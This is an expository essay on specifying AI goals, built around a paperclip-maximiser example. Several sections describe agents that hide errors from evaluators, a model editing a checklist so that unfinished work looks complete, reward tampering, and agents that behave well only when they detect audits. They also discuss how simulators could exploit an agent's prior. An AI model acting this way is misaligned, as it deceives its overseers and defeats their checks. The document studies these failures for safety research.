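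This argument assumes that an agent can commit its future self to a decision if that self remembers the commitment and has the same preferences. An agent created after the toss, in one copy or two, did not exist on Sunday and so could not commit then. For such cases Armstrong adds the assumption that differences in history are irrelevant between decision problems with the same agents, choices, consequences and probabilities.

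Armstrong extends the method to agents that aren't identical by defining a *linking*, a restriction on the joint decisions that two agents could reach. A linking is *self-confirming* if it comes true whenever both agents believe it. For identical agents, "we will choose alike" is self-confirming, but "we will choose differently" is not, because two identical agents who believed it would still choose alike. An agent that follows anthropic decision theory accepts a self-confirming linking with any other agent that would do the same, then maximises expected utility given that linking, using the outsider's probabilities. Armstrong describes the theory as the anthropic version of updateless decision theory, which Dai connected with treating priors as degrees of caring.

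### What the utility function settles

The instruction to maximise paperclips nearly determines how the agent responds to this bet. "As many paperclips as possible" means a total, so the agent accepts. The engineer doesn't have to choose between halfers and thirders, unlike the engineer in the probe example, who has to choose *p*.

An engineer who wants an average must also specify which agents it covers. Suppose it includes Ω other agents who are awake whatever the coin does and who don't bet. Accepting the bet then changes the average by +2/(2 + Ω) after tails and by −1.5/(1 + Ω) after heads. With no other agents, the agent refuses. With two it is indifferent, and with three or more it accepts. Armstrong compares this with a known difficulty for halfers, whose probabilities depend on which observers they count as relevantly like themselves.

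However, whether the agent takes the bet depends on its decision rule as well as its utility function. A causal halfer with the same total utility function refuses the bet. Armstrong answers that the agent on Sunday would want to change that rule, and would if it could. A causal decision theorist may reply that once an agent wakes up, its choice has no effect on the other awakening. This reply is weaker for a paperclip maximiser than for a selfish agent, because all the copies of a paperclip maximiser want the same thing and have nothing to bargain over.

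Armstrong presents the extension to different agents as a practical proposal rather than a claim about the ideal decision theory. The agents still need to agree on how to divide the gains from cooperation, and he leaves aside cases where their decisions are probably but not certainly linked. Some readers will also object that he doesn't say what Beauty should *believe*. I count that against the theory as an account of belief, but an engineer only needs the agent to choose well.

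The outsider's probabilities are still an input, and they were the whole difficulty in the sealed probe example. Copies can also make the agent's bets much more extreme. In Bostrom's Presumptuous Philosopher problem, two theories fit the evidence equally well, but one implies a trillion trillion times as many observers as the other. Suppose the paperclip agent has one copy under the smaller theory and a trillion trillion under the larger, and every copy is offered the same bet on the larger theory. Even if the agent considers both theories equally likely, it will risk nearly a trillion trillion paperclips to win one, because every copy wins if the larger theory is true. Armstrong considers this no stranger than maximising expected utility in any other situation with huge payoffs. But it means that a hypothesis with enough copies of the agent can dominate its choices, and someone could create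 many copies by simulating it.

### An agent that may be simulated

Suppose the agent has wire for 10 paperclips and assigns probability *s* to its world being a simulation. It believes the simulators, if they exist, will reward it for leaving the wire unused. The reward might be 100 paperclips, either inside the simulation or in the simulators' world.

If simulated paperclips count, using the wire is worth 10 in either kind of world. If they don't, it is worth 10(1 − *s*). Leaving the wire is worth 100*s* if the promised paperclips count and 0 if they don't.

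| Reward for leaving the wire | Simulated paperclips count | Simulated paperclips don't count |
|---|---|---|
| 100 in the simulation | Leaves it if *s* > 0.1 | Uses it for any *s* below 1 |
| 100 in the simulators' world | Leaves it if *s* > 0.1 | Leaves it if *s* > 0.091 |

Suppose instead that the agent is sure there is one real version of it and 999 simulated ones, all with the same experiences, and that the reward for leaving the wire unused is 100 simulated paperclips for each simulated version. A thirder would say that the agent is 99.9% likely to be simulated. If simulated paperclips count, all the copies leave the wire, because that policy yields 99,900 paperclips and using the wire yields 10,000. If they don't count, using the wire makes 10 paperclips and leaving it makes none, so the agent uses the wire even though it is almost certain that the wire isn't real.

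Most people who ask for paperclips would probably say that they want real ones. An engineer can't easily write that into an identification rule. For Mennen's agent, a paperclip on the bench is already a pattern in a running program, and a simulated paperclip is a pattern in a program inside that program. A rule could count only the patterns at the outermost level. But if the engineer's own world turned out to be a simulation, such a rule would exclude every paperclip the engineer had ever seen, including the ones on the desk when the engineer thought of the project. (Trained models can also form beliefs about whether engineers are testing them, which the next section discusses.)

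### Simulators in the universal prior

With a universal prior, *s* depends on the lengths of programs, and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano has argued that simulators could exploit this. Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (the Solomonoff prior is another name for the universal prior) summarises the argument that many programs contain beings with preferences, and that those beings will try to influence the prior and will be able to do so effectively.

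*Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* sets out the steps using two imaginary universes. In Predictoria, an agent uses the universal prior to make important decisions. In Adversaria, another simple universe, a civilisation has evolved that wants to influence other universes. The civilisation runs simulations of Predictoria that match the agent's observations up to an important decision, then changes what happens next in the simulations.

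Two kinds of program therefore predict the agent's observations so far equally well. One computes Predictoria and points to the agent's camera, while the other computes Adversaria and points to a simulation there. In a reply quoted in the post, Wei Dai notes that the second program doesn't need extra code to describe the civilisation or its computers, because they arise as the universe runs. Yudkowsky's billion extra galaxies needed no extra code for the same reason.

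The simulators' program may even be the shorter one. The universal prior does not favour observations from a decision-maker over observations from inside a star or a cloud of dust, so the direct program needs extra bits to pick out a camera on a robot. Simulators would simulate only decision-makers, so their program saves some of those bits. If it is 10 bits shorter overall, its weight is 1,024 times as large and *s* is about 0.999. As with H1 and H2, a single bit can change the agent's choice. Wherever the table gives a threshold, the agent leaves its wire alone if the simulators' program is 3 bits longer than the direct one, and uses it if that program is 4 bits longer.

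The post's author had previously dismissed the argument because he thought that if the best available prior gives weight to simulators, we should too. He changed his mind because the universal prior doesn't assume that the predictor runs on a computer somewhere in the world, which we know is true of any predictor we could build. The prior is therefore wrong about something, and simulators could take advantage of the mistake.

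He still lists many obstacles. Adversaria has to be simple and evolve intelligent life fairly early, because pointing to a very late time takes more bits. Its inhabitants have to care about other universes, have enormous computing power, and perhaps coordinate with rival simulators. Predictoria also has to be computable. The simulators lose influence as time passes. A program that interferes at a particular moment has to specify that moment, and only a few moments have short descriptions. Each important decision that passes without interference rules out some simulator hypotheses, although the agent might need many years to become confident. He guesses that the prior is not malign in practice.

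Another reply, in *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*, is that nobody inside a computable universe can compute the universal prior, so the simulators can't use it or exactly simulate anyone who does. This defeats the most literal version of the argument, but it leaves open whether simulators could influence an agent that uses a computable approximation, which is the only kind anyone could build.

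A speed prior might help by penalising simulators for all the surroundings they have to compute. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* discusses this proposal, but its author doesn't expect it to work by itself. A commenter on the post about Predictoria adds that a strict limit on running time would usually exclude our universe too.

Other commenters disagree about whether a better decision theory would solve the problem. One suggests that an agent could refuse to do what simulators want, which would leave them no reason to simulate it. Another objects that the agent needs beliefs about its situation before it can apply any decision theory, and that to the agent a malign hypothesis is just another belief about how the world works. Refusal works in the case of the 999 simulated copies, since an agent that gives simulated paperclips no value can ignore simulators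 who offer only those. But the agent has to be able to tell which of its hypotheses contain simulators, and the simulators can still offer paperclips in their own world.

### Defining value over computations

In *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Kosoy and Appel trace the simulators' advantage to the *bridge rule* that each of AIXI's hypotheses must include to translate between the physical world and the agent's inputs and outputs. They propose hypotheses about physics that give the agent no special place, and a utility function that depends on which computations the universe runs.

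In *Infra-Bayesianism*, the agent has a credal set, which is a set of probability distributions, and judges an action by its worst expected result, as with the Choquet integral. AXRP's interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022) gives the example of a stream of bits in which the agent has no idea how the odd-numbered bits behave. A Bayesian who treats those bits as fair coin tosses is badly wrong if only a third of them are ones. An infra-Bayesian can include this possibility in its set.

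Kosoy and Appel specify which computations are running by considering every way the results of all programs might turn out. Let *y* be one complete list of results, and let α be the set of lists consistent with the state of the physical world. If somebody works out 7 × 9 on a calculator, every list in α gives the answer 63, and the computation counts as running. If nothing in the universe depends on the answer, α also contains lists with other answers. The agent tries to minimise a loss L(*y*, α), which is a utility function with the sign reversed.

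A function called the *bridge transform* takes beliefs about programs and physics and calculates which computations may be running. Suppose a lamp is green with probability 0.9 if a certain program outputs 0, and with probability 0.2 if it outputs 1. These two distributions overlap by 0.2 on green and 0.1 on red, so the transform allows a probability of at most 0.3 that the program isn't running. If the lamp behaved identically under both outputs, that maximum would be 1.

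For a diamond maximiser, the engineer picks a theory of physics in which "diamond" has a clear meaning, and the agent counts the diamonds in a history if the universe runs the computation that produces that history. The diamonds count however the world stores them and whether or not anyone sees them. The same approach would work for paperclips. In the probe example, the full program computes the landing site and the trimmed program doesn't, so the agent can value them differently even though they produce the same observations. The agent still needs a prior to decide how likely each program is.

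This approach also counts simulated paperclips, because a computation is equally real wherever it runs. But α records only which results the world depends on, so running an identical computation again adds nothing. Kosoy and Appel haven't worked out what to do if the chosen theory of physics involves chance.

Without bridge rules, simulators lose much of their advantage. Kosoy and Appel say that attacks by simulators remain possible, but that the malign hypotheses would no longer be overwhelmingly likely compared with the true one. Removing bridge rules also removes other odd beliefs. For AIXI, a law that physics changes when the camera goes black has a short description, because AIXI's hypotheses are written in terms of the camera's pixels. In terms of fundamental physics, a camera is a very complicated object, so the same law needs a long description and gets little weight.

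### The monotonicity principle

The original theory restricts what an agent can value. Under its *monotonicity principle*, which Kosoy puts roughly as "the more computations the universe runs, the better", the loss can never go up when the universe runs more computations. If an agent cares only about the experiences of being in a red room and being in a green room, then having neither experience must be the worst case and having both must be the best, whatever the agent thinks of green rooms.

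The principle arises because the bridge transform can establish that a computation is running but never that it isn't. A closer look at the world might always reveal some small feature that depends on another computation. If a loss function penalised a computation, the agent would assume the worst and treat that computation as already running, so the penalty wouldn't deter it from anything.

It follows that the destruction of the universe is always the worst outcome, and that adding a separate world can never make things worse, however much suffering the new world contains. But people can imagine worlds worse than nothing. Kosoy and Appel consider several responses, including that humans aren't perfect physicalists, that the formalism is wrong somewhere, and that we should accept the odd consequences.

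The principle restricts a paperclip maximiser less, since it never objects to an extra paperclip. But an agent that values the average per awakening violates the principle, because adding one poor awakening lowers the average. Kosoy and Appel's loss functions use the best history that the universe runs, not the total across histories, so if one world contains 100 paperclips, adding 10 in a completely separate world doesn't reduce the loss.

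A later post, *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, removes the restriction. Its new bridge transform starts from the possibilities in which as few computations are running as the evidence allows, so an agent can conclude that a computation isn't running and can prefer that it not run. An agent with several copies can now also care about copies other than the best-off one.

Under the old transform, making a belief more specific never adds possibilities to the result, but the new transform lacks this property. For example, an agent that knows nothing about how physics and computation are related ought to consider every relation possible, but the new transform makes it confident that they are unrelated. Kosoy and Appel had considered a similar change and expected it to damage the agent's ability to learn. According to the later post, the biggest remaining gap is the lack of a learning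 theory, and nobody has proved a regret bound for a physicalist agent of either kind.

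## Setting the goal by training instead of by code

In the designs so far, an engineer writes down a utility function or a rule for finding one. Engineers usually build today's AI systems without writing a utility function for the finished system. They let a program act, score the results, and have a training algorithm adjust the program's internal numbers so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely.

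In Hear This Idea's interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, the hosts ask why we can't just tell the system what to do. Cohen, an AI safety researcher, answers that an agent has observations and actions, and that nobody has a clear way to combine these with a sentence about the goal to get a program that does what the sentence means. A language model can read the sentence, but how it responds still depends on its training.

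A trained system also needn't work like AIXI, which receives its reward as an input and plans to get more. In some training methods, the score goes only to the algorithm that adjusts the system. Other methods add a component that learns to predict future scores, or have the system plan with a learned model that includes them.

Under any of these methods, the score can depend only on what an evaluator or sensor registers. An evaluator who watches a probe cross the horizon cannot give it a higher score for making 100 paperclips afterwards than for making none.

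### What an evaluator's choices measure

In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people compare pairs of runs, an algorithm infers a reward function from their choices, and the system learns to get high rewards. Companies have used RLHF or variants of it to train ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude.

Let G(s) be the *return* of a run s, meaning the total reward it really deserves. The usual model supposes that a person prefers s to another run s′ with probability

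σ(β(G(s) − G(s′))), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x)

and β measures how reliably the person picks the better run. With β = 1, a run that is better by 2 wins about 88% of the time. From enough comparisons, the algorithm can work out the difference in return between any two runs, which is all it needs to find the best policy.

This assumes that the person sees everything that matters. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, drop that assumption. In their model, the evaluator sees only an observation *o* and has a belief B(s | *o*) about which run produced it. These beliefs form a matrix B, with a row for each observation and a column for each run. For the probe, an evaluator who gives H1 a probability of 0.3 has this matrix:

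| What the evaluator sees | 10 on the bench | 100 past the horizon | None past the horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paperclips appear on the bench | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| The probe leaves | 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

Multiplying the matrix by the true returns of 10, 100 and 0 gives the returns the evaluator expects, 10 for the first observation and 30 for the second. The evaluator's choices reveal only these two numbers. An algorithm that assumes the evaluator saw everything will therefore assign a return of 30 to every launch, whatever happens past the horizon. This is the same result as u′, except that the 0.3 now comes from the evaluator's unwritten belief.

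Lang and colleagues assume that people choose between expected returns according to the formula above. They acknowledge that real people don't, but expect the practical problems to be at least as bad as the ones their model predicts.

### A policy that hides its errors

In the main example, an agent installs a driver and then may try to install a second program that depends on it. The evaluator sees only a log. Installing the driver earns 1 point. The second installation earns 10 points if it succeeds and loses 5 if it fails. The agent can also run the second installation with error messages switched off, so that a failure leaves no trace in the log. The evaluator would deduct 1 extra point for a hidden failure, but a log that shows only the driver installation could also mean that the agent stopped after the first step.

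The outcome depends on how likely the second installation is to succeed and on the evaluator's suspicion, which is the probability they assign to a hidden failure when they see such a log. The table shows average returns for two cases. "Apparent" means the return that the evaluator's choices imply.

| Policy | True (50% success, 50% suspicion) | Apparent | True (10% success, 90% suspicion) | Apparent |
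|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop after the driver | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Continue and log errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Continue and hide errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

In the first case, logging errors is best, but RLHF trains the agent to hide them. A logged failure always loses 5 points. A hidden failure actually loses 6, but it appears to lose only 3 because the evaluator suspects it half the time. With these penalties, hiding errors looks better whenever the evaluator suspects a hidden failure less than 5/6 of the time. This can happen without the agent wanting to deceive anyone, because training makes the policy with the higher apparent return more likely.

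A more suspicious evaluator prevents this but causes a different problem. In the second case, the installation will probably fail, so the agent ought to stop after the driver. But stopping leaves the kind of log the evaluator distrusts. RLHF therefore trains the agent to attempt the installation openly so that the evaluator can see it isn't hiding anything, even though this loses an average of 3.5 points compared with stopping.

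Lang and colleagues call the first failure *deceptive inflation*, because the policy makes the agent look better by leading the evaluator to overestimate its results. In the second, which they call *overjustification*, the agent gives up real value to stop the evaluator from underestimating its results. They compare this to a doctoral student who spends a weekly meeting going over last week's work in detail and leaves no time to discuss what to do next. Their proof assumes that a given run always produces the same observation. Under that assumption, if RLHF picks a policy that isn't truly optimal over a truly optimal one that looks worse, the chosen policy shows at least one of these failures. There is an exception for an ideal evaluator who knows exactly which policy the agent follows and how the environment works, because that evaluator's estimates would be right on average.

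They also trained agents on a simulated evaluator's choices. When they varied the suspicion and the penalty for hiding, the agents switched from hiding errors to logging them exactly where the theory predicted. Similar behaviour occurs in less artificial settings. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes work by Denison and colleagues in which a language model edited a file without its simulated evaluator's knowledge, so that an unfinished checklist appeared complete. It also cites experiments by Wen and colleagues in which models led people with limited time or expertise to overrate the models' answers and programs.

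### When the engineer knows what the evaluator believes

An engineer who knows the matrix B can stop treating the evaluator's choices as judgements of what really happened, but the choices may still leave part of the return function undetermined.

Suppose we change the returns of some runs in such a way that the changes average out to zero under the evaluator's belief, whatever the evaluator observes. The evaluator would then make exactly the same choices as before. In matrix terms, these changes form the *kernel* of B. The new return function must also be one that the engineer could get by assigning a reward to each state and adding up the rewards along each run. If Γ is the matrix that does this adding, its *image* is the set of all such return functions. Lang and colleagues prove that the choices determine the return function only up to a constant and any element of

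ker B ∩ im Γ

The constant doesn't affect the agent's choices, but the rest can. In the probe example, the evaluator's choices show only that 0.3 × (the value of 100 paperclips past the horizon) + 0.7 × (the value of none) = 30. Many pairs of values satisfy this equation:

| Return function | 100 past the horizon | None past the horizon | Launch if the agent's *p* is 0.05 | Launch if the agent's *p* is 0.6 |
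|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | 100 | 0 | 5 | 60 |
| Indifferent | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Reversed | 0 | 42.9 | 40.7 | 17.1 |

All three value a launch at 30 if the agent shares the evaluator's probability of 0.3. If the agent has a better estimate, for example because it understands physics better, the return functions give a launch different values. When *p* is 0.05, an agent with the intended returns stays at the bench, while the other two launch. The agent with reversed returns prefers that the probe find nothing, and no comparison by this evaluator could reveal this preference.

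The installation example has the same weakness. A successful installation looks the same in the log whether or not the agent switched off error messages. If the evaluator considers both cases equally likely, we could add 10 points to every success with error messages off and subtract 10 from every success with them on without changing the evaluator's choices. But an agent trained on the altered returns would hide its errors.

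The ambiguity sometimes disappears because rewards belong to states, and the same state occurs in several runs. In a second example from Lang and colleagues, a log that mentions only the first installation means either that the second succeeded quietly or that the agent stopped without attempting it. The evaluator cannot tell which happened. But the value of stopping can be determined from other runs that the evaluator can identify with certainty, including one in which the second installation visibly fails. The evaluator's average for the ambiguous log then determines the value of a quiet success.

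Lang and colleagues compared ordinary RLHF agents with agents that took the evaluator's beliefs into account on four versions of these two examples. The ordinary agents never learned the best policy, but the belief-aware agents learned it in three of the four versions. The belief-aware agents failed in the version of the first example where the chance of success and the evaluator's suspicion were both 50%, because the evaluator's choices there leave the return function ambiguous. The theory predicts the same ambiguity in one of the versions where they succeeded, and Lang and colleagues attribute that success to luck.

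If there is no ambiguity, a small error in the engineer's version of B causes only a small error in the inferred returns. This is reassuring, since nobody can write down another person's beliefs exactly. In a complex environment, people don't even have beliefs about complete runs.

### Beliefs about features

Lang and Forré therefore model the evaluator as thinking in terms of *features*, which are general properties of a run, such as whether a robot's hand is holding a ball. Let λ(s) list how strongly each feature is present in run s, and let ε(*o*) list how strongly the evaluator believes it to be present after observing *o*. If R gives the evaluator's liking for each feature, then

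true return = λ(s) · R
evaluator's score = ε(*o*) · R

where the dot means multiplying each feature's strength by its value and adding up the results. In an early RLHF experiment, a simulated robot hand learned to hover between the camera and a ball, because evaluators who watched the video thought that it was holding the ball. An engineer who knew this could credit the positive score to holding the ball, and train the hand to do that instead.

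Suppose the only features in the probe example are the numbers of paperclips on the bench and past the horizon. The evaluator believes that a bench run has the features (10, 0) and that a launch has (0, 30), and scores them 10 and 30. The engineer can infer that a paperclip is worth 1 in either place. The agent can then combine this value with its own probability for H1, and correct *p* later if necessary. Unlike u′, this utility function separates the value of a paperclip from the probability that it exists.

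The engineer ruled out the indifferent and reversed return functions by assuming that value is proportional to the number of paperclips, which makes having none past the horizon worth 0. The scores didn't establish this assumption. The engineer also has to know how many paperclips the evaluator expects from a launch. If the engineer thought the evaluator expected 60, they would infer from the score of 30 that each paperclip is worth only 0.5, and the agent would launch only if *p* exceeded 0.2.

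Suppose the evaluator might also just like watching launches. This adds a third feature, equal to 1 for every launch, and the score of 30 could come entirely from it. Lang and Forré call a belief model *complete* if the scores leave no ambiguity, and prove that a model is complete when the evaluator's believed features linearly cover all feature combinations that can occur. Two scores can't cover three independent features, so this model is incomplete.

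One suggested way to get more information is to use simulated situations as well as real ones. An engineer could show the evaluator a simulation of a probe that is certain to make 100 paperclips past the horizon. A score of 100 would show that the paperclips account for all the value, while a score of 30 would show that the evaluator just likes launches. The real landing site stays hidden, but the evaluator can still say what they would want to happen there. Training can therefore settle a question that the word "paperclips" leaves open, provided somebody thinks to ask it.

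Nobody has a full list of an evaluator's features. Lang and Forré show that an engineer can use a different list if it *covers* the true one, meaning it can represent every return function and every pattern of scores that the true list allows. For example, a longer list works if a linear formula converts its features into the evaluator's consistently with the evaluator's beliefs about each observation, and if the resulting model is complete. Lang and Forré propose building such lists from the internal representations of large pretrained models, but call the proposal preliminary and haven't tested it.

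### Asking the system what it knows

The engineer could also let the evaluator question the system, which may know things the evaluator can't see. Lang and colleagues explain that evaluators who could do this would be closer to observing everything. Getting the system to reveal what it knows is the problem that Paul Christiano and colleagues named *eliciting latent knowledge* in 2021.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" uses the example of a diamond in a vault. An AI runs the vault's defences, and the owner watches the diamond through a camera. A thief could take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the lens. The AI may represent the theft in its world model, but the owner sees a diamond whether or not it has been stolen. Rewarding the AI when the owner sees a diamond has the same flaw as rewarding an agent for paperclips on camera.

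The owner might train part of the system to answer "Is the diamond still there?", using past cases in which the owner believes they know the answer. The system could do well in training either by reporting what its world model represents or by working out what a person looking at the camera image would believe. The two methods give different answers only when something would fool the owner.

Errors in the training data favour the second method. Suppose the owner labels 1,000 cases and a thief has fooled the owner in 10 of them. A system that reports the truth matches 990 of the labels, while one that predicts the owner's beliefs matches all 1,000. If the owner opened the vault in those 10 cases and corrected the labels, the scores would be reversed. But the owner doesn't know which 10 cases to check, and a more capable thief might leave no reason for suspicion. Lang and colleagues mention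 the related idea of mixing expensive evaluations that show everything with cheap ones that show only part, to get the most from a limited budget.

In 2024, Lang and colleagues described the problem as unsolved. They noted that with a solution, engineers might not need to model the evaluator's beliefs, but would instead have to understand the system's beliefs and translate its concepts into human ones. This is the pointers problem again, with the trained system's world model in place of a hand-built one.

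Nobody can check on the probe, whereas the owner can open the vault. Even a system that always reported its world model accurately could report only a 0.3 probability for H1, and a system that had learned something like the trimmed program would have nothing to report.

### Two hypotheses about what a reward measures

In the interview, Cohen imagines that engineers have a magic box that always accurately displays how good the world is, as a number between 0 and 1. To connect it to an agent, the engineers point a camera at the display, run software that reads the number, and send the result to the agent as a reward. The agent has to learn how its actions affect the number, because nobody can give it a complete model of the world the way programmers can give a chess program the rules of chess.

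Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that an agent trained by reward can't tell whether the engineers were satisfied by the state of the world that the reward represents or by the sending of the reward itself. No observation can refute the second hypothesis, because the agent observes the world only through messages such as the reward.

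Suppose the box displays the number of paperclips on this side of the horizon. The agent could also hold a card with "1,000" on it in front of the camera. The first hypothesis, that the number of paperclips is what matters, itself has two versions, since paperclips past the horizon might or might not count. With *p* = 0.3, the agent's options have these values:

| What the reward measures | Bench | Launch | Card |
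|---|---|---|---|
| The number that reaches the agent | 10 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Paperclips on this side of the horizon | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Paperclips anywhere | 10 | 30 | 0 |

An agent that has only worked at the bench has evidence that fits all three rows equally well. If it doesn't know which row is right and counts a point in one row as equal to a point in another, it values the card at 1,000 times the probability of the first row. The card is then worth more to it than the bench if that probability is above 1%.

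The agent could experiment by holding up the card for one step. If it had expected the number it receives always to equal the number of paperclips, it would learn that this is false. But it might already have believed that the engineers care about paperclips and that the card merely causes a false reading. That belief and the belief that the reading is what matters both predict a reading of 1,000, so the experiment can't distinguish between them. The agent's choice therefore depends on its prior, as it does for the probe. The delusion box illustrates a similar problem for agents whose rewards are simply whatever they receive, but here the agent is trying to find out what the engineers want.

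The argument assumes that a sufficiently advanced agent will be at least as good as people at coming up with hypotheses about how its environment works, including how its rewards arise. It also assumes that the agent plans ahead, can interfere with the signal, and does not start out almost certain that the goal is something other than the signal.

Critics object mainly to the idea that a trained agent pursues whatever it thinks the reward measures, because training with rewards can produce other motives. A monk may realise that a drug would feel more rewarding than any meditation, and refuse it because it would change what he cares about. Similarly, a trained agent might understand that the card would produce a high reward and have no interest in using it. The critics accept that such an agent may still try to take control of its rewards, but to stop further training from changing its goals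 rather than to get a high number.

A defender can answer that the agent's deeper motives don't matter if it aims for high reward. We can predict roughly what would happen to a fugitive who tried to walk into the White House, even if we don't know why he wanted to go there. This reply is fair for an agent that deliberately seeks reward, but it doesn't show that training produces such agents. The argument seems strongest for systems built to learn about their reward and plan for it, and weaker for systems that never receive the score.

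Cohen and colleagues also discuss several ways to avoid the problem, and their main worries about each. These would affect the agent's options differently:

- A *myopic* agent maximises only its next reward. It has no reason to spend weeks gaining control of its reward signal, but it would still pick up a card that works at once.
- An agent that imitates people ignores the card if the people it copies do. It launches the probe only if they would.
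- A *quantilizer* picks at random from the better actions among those that a person might plausibly take, so it rarely does anything as unusual as holding up the card.
- A strongly risk-averse agent judges each action by the worst row of the table. It gets at least 10 from the bench and may get 0 from the card, so it stays at the bench. But it won't launch the probe either, even if it is certain of H1.

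The last result is a problem for anyone who wants paperclips past the horizon, because caution about whether the reward measures only a signal also rules out paperclips that produce no signal. Cohen and colleagues also consider *inverse reinforcement learning*, in which the agent infers people's goals from their actions. This is also difficult, because people's actions depend on their beliefs too.

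### Rewards that mix goals with beliefs

Even an evaluator who sees everything may give misleading feedback. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. An AI assistant might infer that she enjoys vegetables more, but she may dislike them and choose them only because she thinks they are healthy. If so, she would like the assistant to find a healthier ice cream.

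Marklund and colleagues distinguish the *reward* of a state, which is how good it is in itself, from its *value*, which includes what a person expects to follow. Let r be the true reward and V\* the value of each state if the agent acts as well as possible from then on. A learned reward function r̂ conflates the two to degree β (no relation to the β in the choice formula) if, apart from a change of scale and an added constant,

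r̂ = (1 − β)r + βV\*

We can turn the paper's main example into a paperclip workshop. The agent waits for wire, which arrives with a probability of 1/15 at each step. It then warms up a machine, which uses 1 paperclip, runs the machine to make 20, and goes back to waiting for wire. A full cycle takes 17 steps on average and gains 19 paperclips, or about 1.1 per step. The agent could instead keep the machine warming up forever and lose 1 paperclip per step, which is the worst policy available.

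An evaluator who knows how the machine works is pleased to see it warming up, because 20 paperclips will follow. Measured from the waiting state, warming up has a value of 16.8, even though its true reward is −1. A little of this value in the learned reward is enough to ruin the agent's behaviour. Once β exceeds about 0.13, the agent gets more learned reward by warming the machine forever than by making paperclips, because it can do so at every step but can make a batch only when wire arrives. If deliveries came every 1,000 steps on average and each batch made 1,000 paperclips, the threshold would fall to about 0.002.

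Common training methods can produce much more conflation than this. Suppose an evaluator compares clips of single steps that begin in the same state. The evaluator prefers the clip that ends in the more promising state, but the algorithm assumes the evaluator is judging only the rewards in the clip. Marklund and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and enough comparisons to connect all the states, the learned reward equals V\* plus a constant, which is complete conflation. In the workshop, the agent would then warm the machine forever if a batch contained as few as 2 paperclips. With longer clips, the learned reward is a mixture of reward and value, and the agent can still fail.

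Marklund and colleagues show that an agent with such a reward doesn't always make progress as a person would, even though it gets credit for each useful step. The danger is greatest when the agent can't reach the real goal often but can stay indefinitely in an unrewarding state that usually leads to it.

An agent playing the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* had to climb a ladder on its way to a key, and its reward function, learned from human feedback, gave it credit for climbing. Completing the level would have ended the game and the rewards, so the agent stayed at the top of the ladder. A hypothetical AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder, trained on transcripts of successful treatment, could fail in a similar way. Because it gets credit whenever a patient resists a compulsion for a minute, it might ask for one-minute exercises forever and never cure anyone.

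The main theorems cover only the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues say their definition of conflation is probably too strict for real systems. Engineers can also give credit for intermediate steps without changing which policies are best, if they choose the credits by a suitable formula. Knox and colleagues showed that one such choice is to penalise each action by how much worse it is than the best action available. But their agents did badly when the rewards only approximated this quantity.

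In the probe example, conflation has the same effect as the device in an earlier design that gave AIXI 30 points for every launch, but nobody has to build it. An evaluator who approves of a launch because they expect the probe to make paperclips may teach the agent that launching is good in itself. The agent would then keep sending probes even after the engineers learned that there was nothing past the horizon, and might send them empty if the evaluator had never checked the cargo.

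### When the system may be under test

Trained systems can also behave differently depending on whether they expect someone to check their work. In the first installation case, the chance of success and the evaluator's suspicion are both 50%. If the engineers sometimes audit a run by examining everything that happened, hiding errors earns 3 on average in audited runs and 4.5 in others, while logging them earns 3.5 either way.

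If the agent assigns probability *t* to being audited, hiding errors has an expected return of 4.5 − 1.5*t*, so the agent hides its errors when *t* is below 2/3. An agent that can recognise an audit will log its errors during audits and hide them the rest of the time. Engineers who looked only at the audits would never see it hide an error. They could prevent this by making audits impossible to recognise, but they would then need to audit more than two-thirds of runs or increase the penalty for hiding errors.

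An agent that cares about real paperclips has a different reason to distinguish tests from reality. If it believes its workshop is a simulation, it has no direct reason to make paperclips there. It may still make them to influence the engineers, for instance if good results would lead them to put it in charge of a real factory. In both cases, the agent acts differently when its beliefs about its situation change, even though its instructions and utility function stay the same.

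We can't infer a utility function from such a change. Suppose a language model logs its errors in 98 of 100 runs that look like tests, and in only 40 of 100 that look real. These figures fit the expected utility calculation above, but they also fit a model that has learned separate habits from two kinds of training examples. Such a model might have seen careful work in texts about examinations and careless work elsewhere, and never estimated the chance of an audit or compared outcomes. Training adjusts what a system does in the situations it meets, but it doesn't require the system's choices in different situations to follow from a single set of preferences.

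## Checking from behaviour what the agent values

Suppose an inspector has to judge whether a finished agent cares about paperclips that nobody will ever see. The inspector offers the agent choices between the bench and the probe, and sees it launch the probe.

One launch shows only that the agent values launching at more than 10 paperclips on the bench. The inspector can learn more by adding wire to the bench until the agent stops launching. If it launches when the bench would make 29 paperclips and stays when the bench would make 31, it values a launch at about 30. At least three agents fit this result:

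- The *full-count* agent gives H1 a probability of 0.3 and counts all 100 hidden paperclips, which makes 30.
- The *half-count* agent gives H1 a probability of 0.6 but counts a hidden paperclip as half a visible one, which makes 0.6 × 50 = 30.
- The *fixed-value* agent uses u′, so its utility function simply lists a launch as worth 30.

Testing with a bigger probe doesn't distinguish the first two agents if the engineer has worked out u′ for every size of probe. If the probe could make 200 paperclips under H1, both would value a launch at 60. The test would expose an agent that just likes launches, because it would still value one at 30.

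### Savage's theorem and what it assumes

The statistician Leonard Savage published the best-known theory of how to infer beliefs from choices in 1954. It describes a set of *states*, which are the ways the world might be, and a set of *consequences*. An *act* f assigns a consequence f(s) to every state s. Savage proved that if a person's preferences among all possible acts satisfy certain axioms, the person ranks the acts as if by their expected utility,

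Σ_s π(s) × u(f(s))

where π is a probability and u a utility function. The choices determine u up to a change of scale and an added constant, and given u they determine π uniquely. So it seems that an inspector who saw enough choices could work out the agent's probability for H1.

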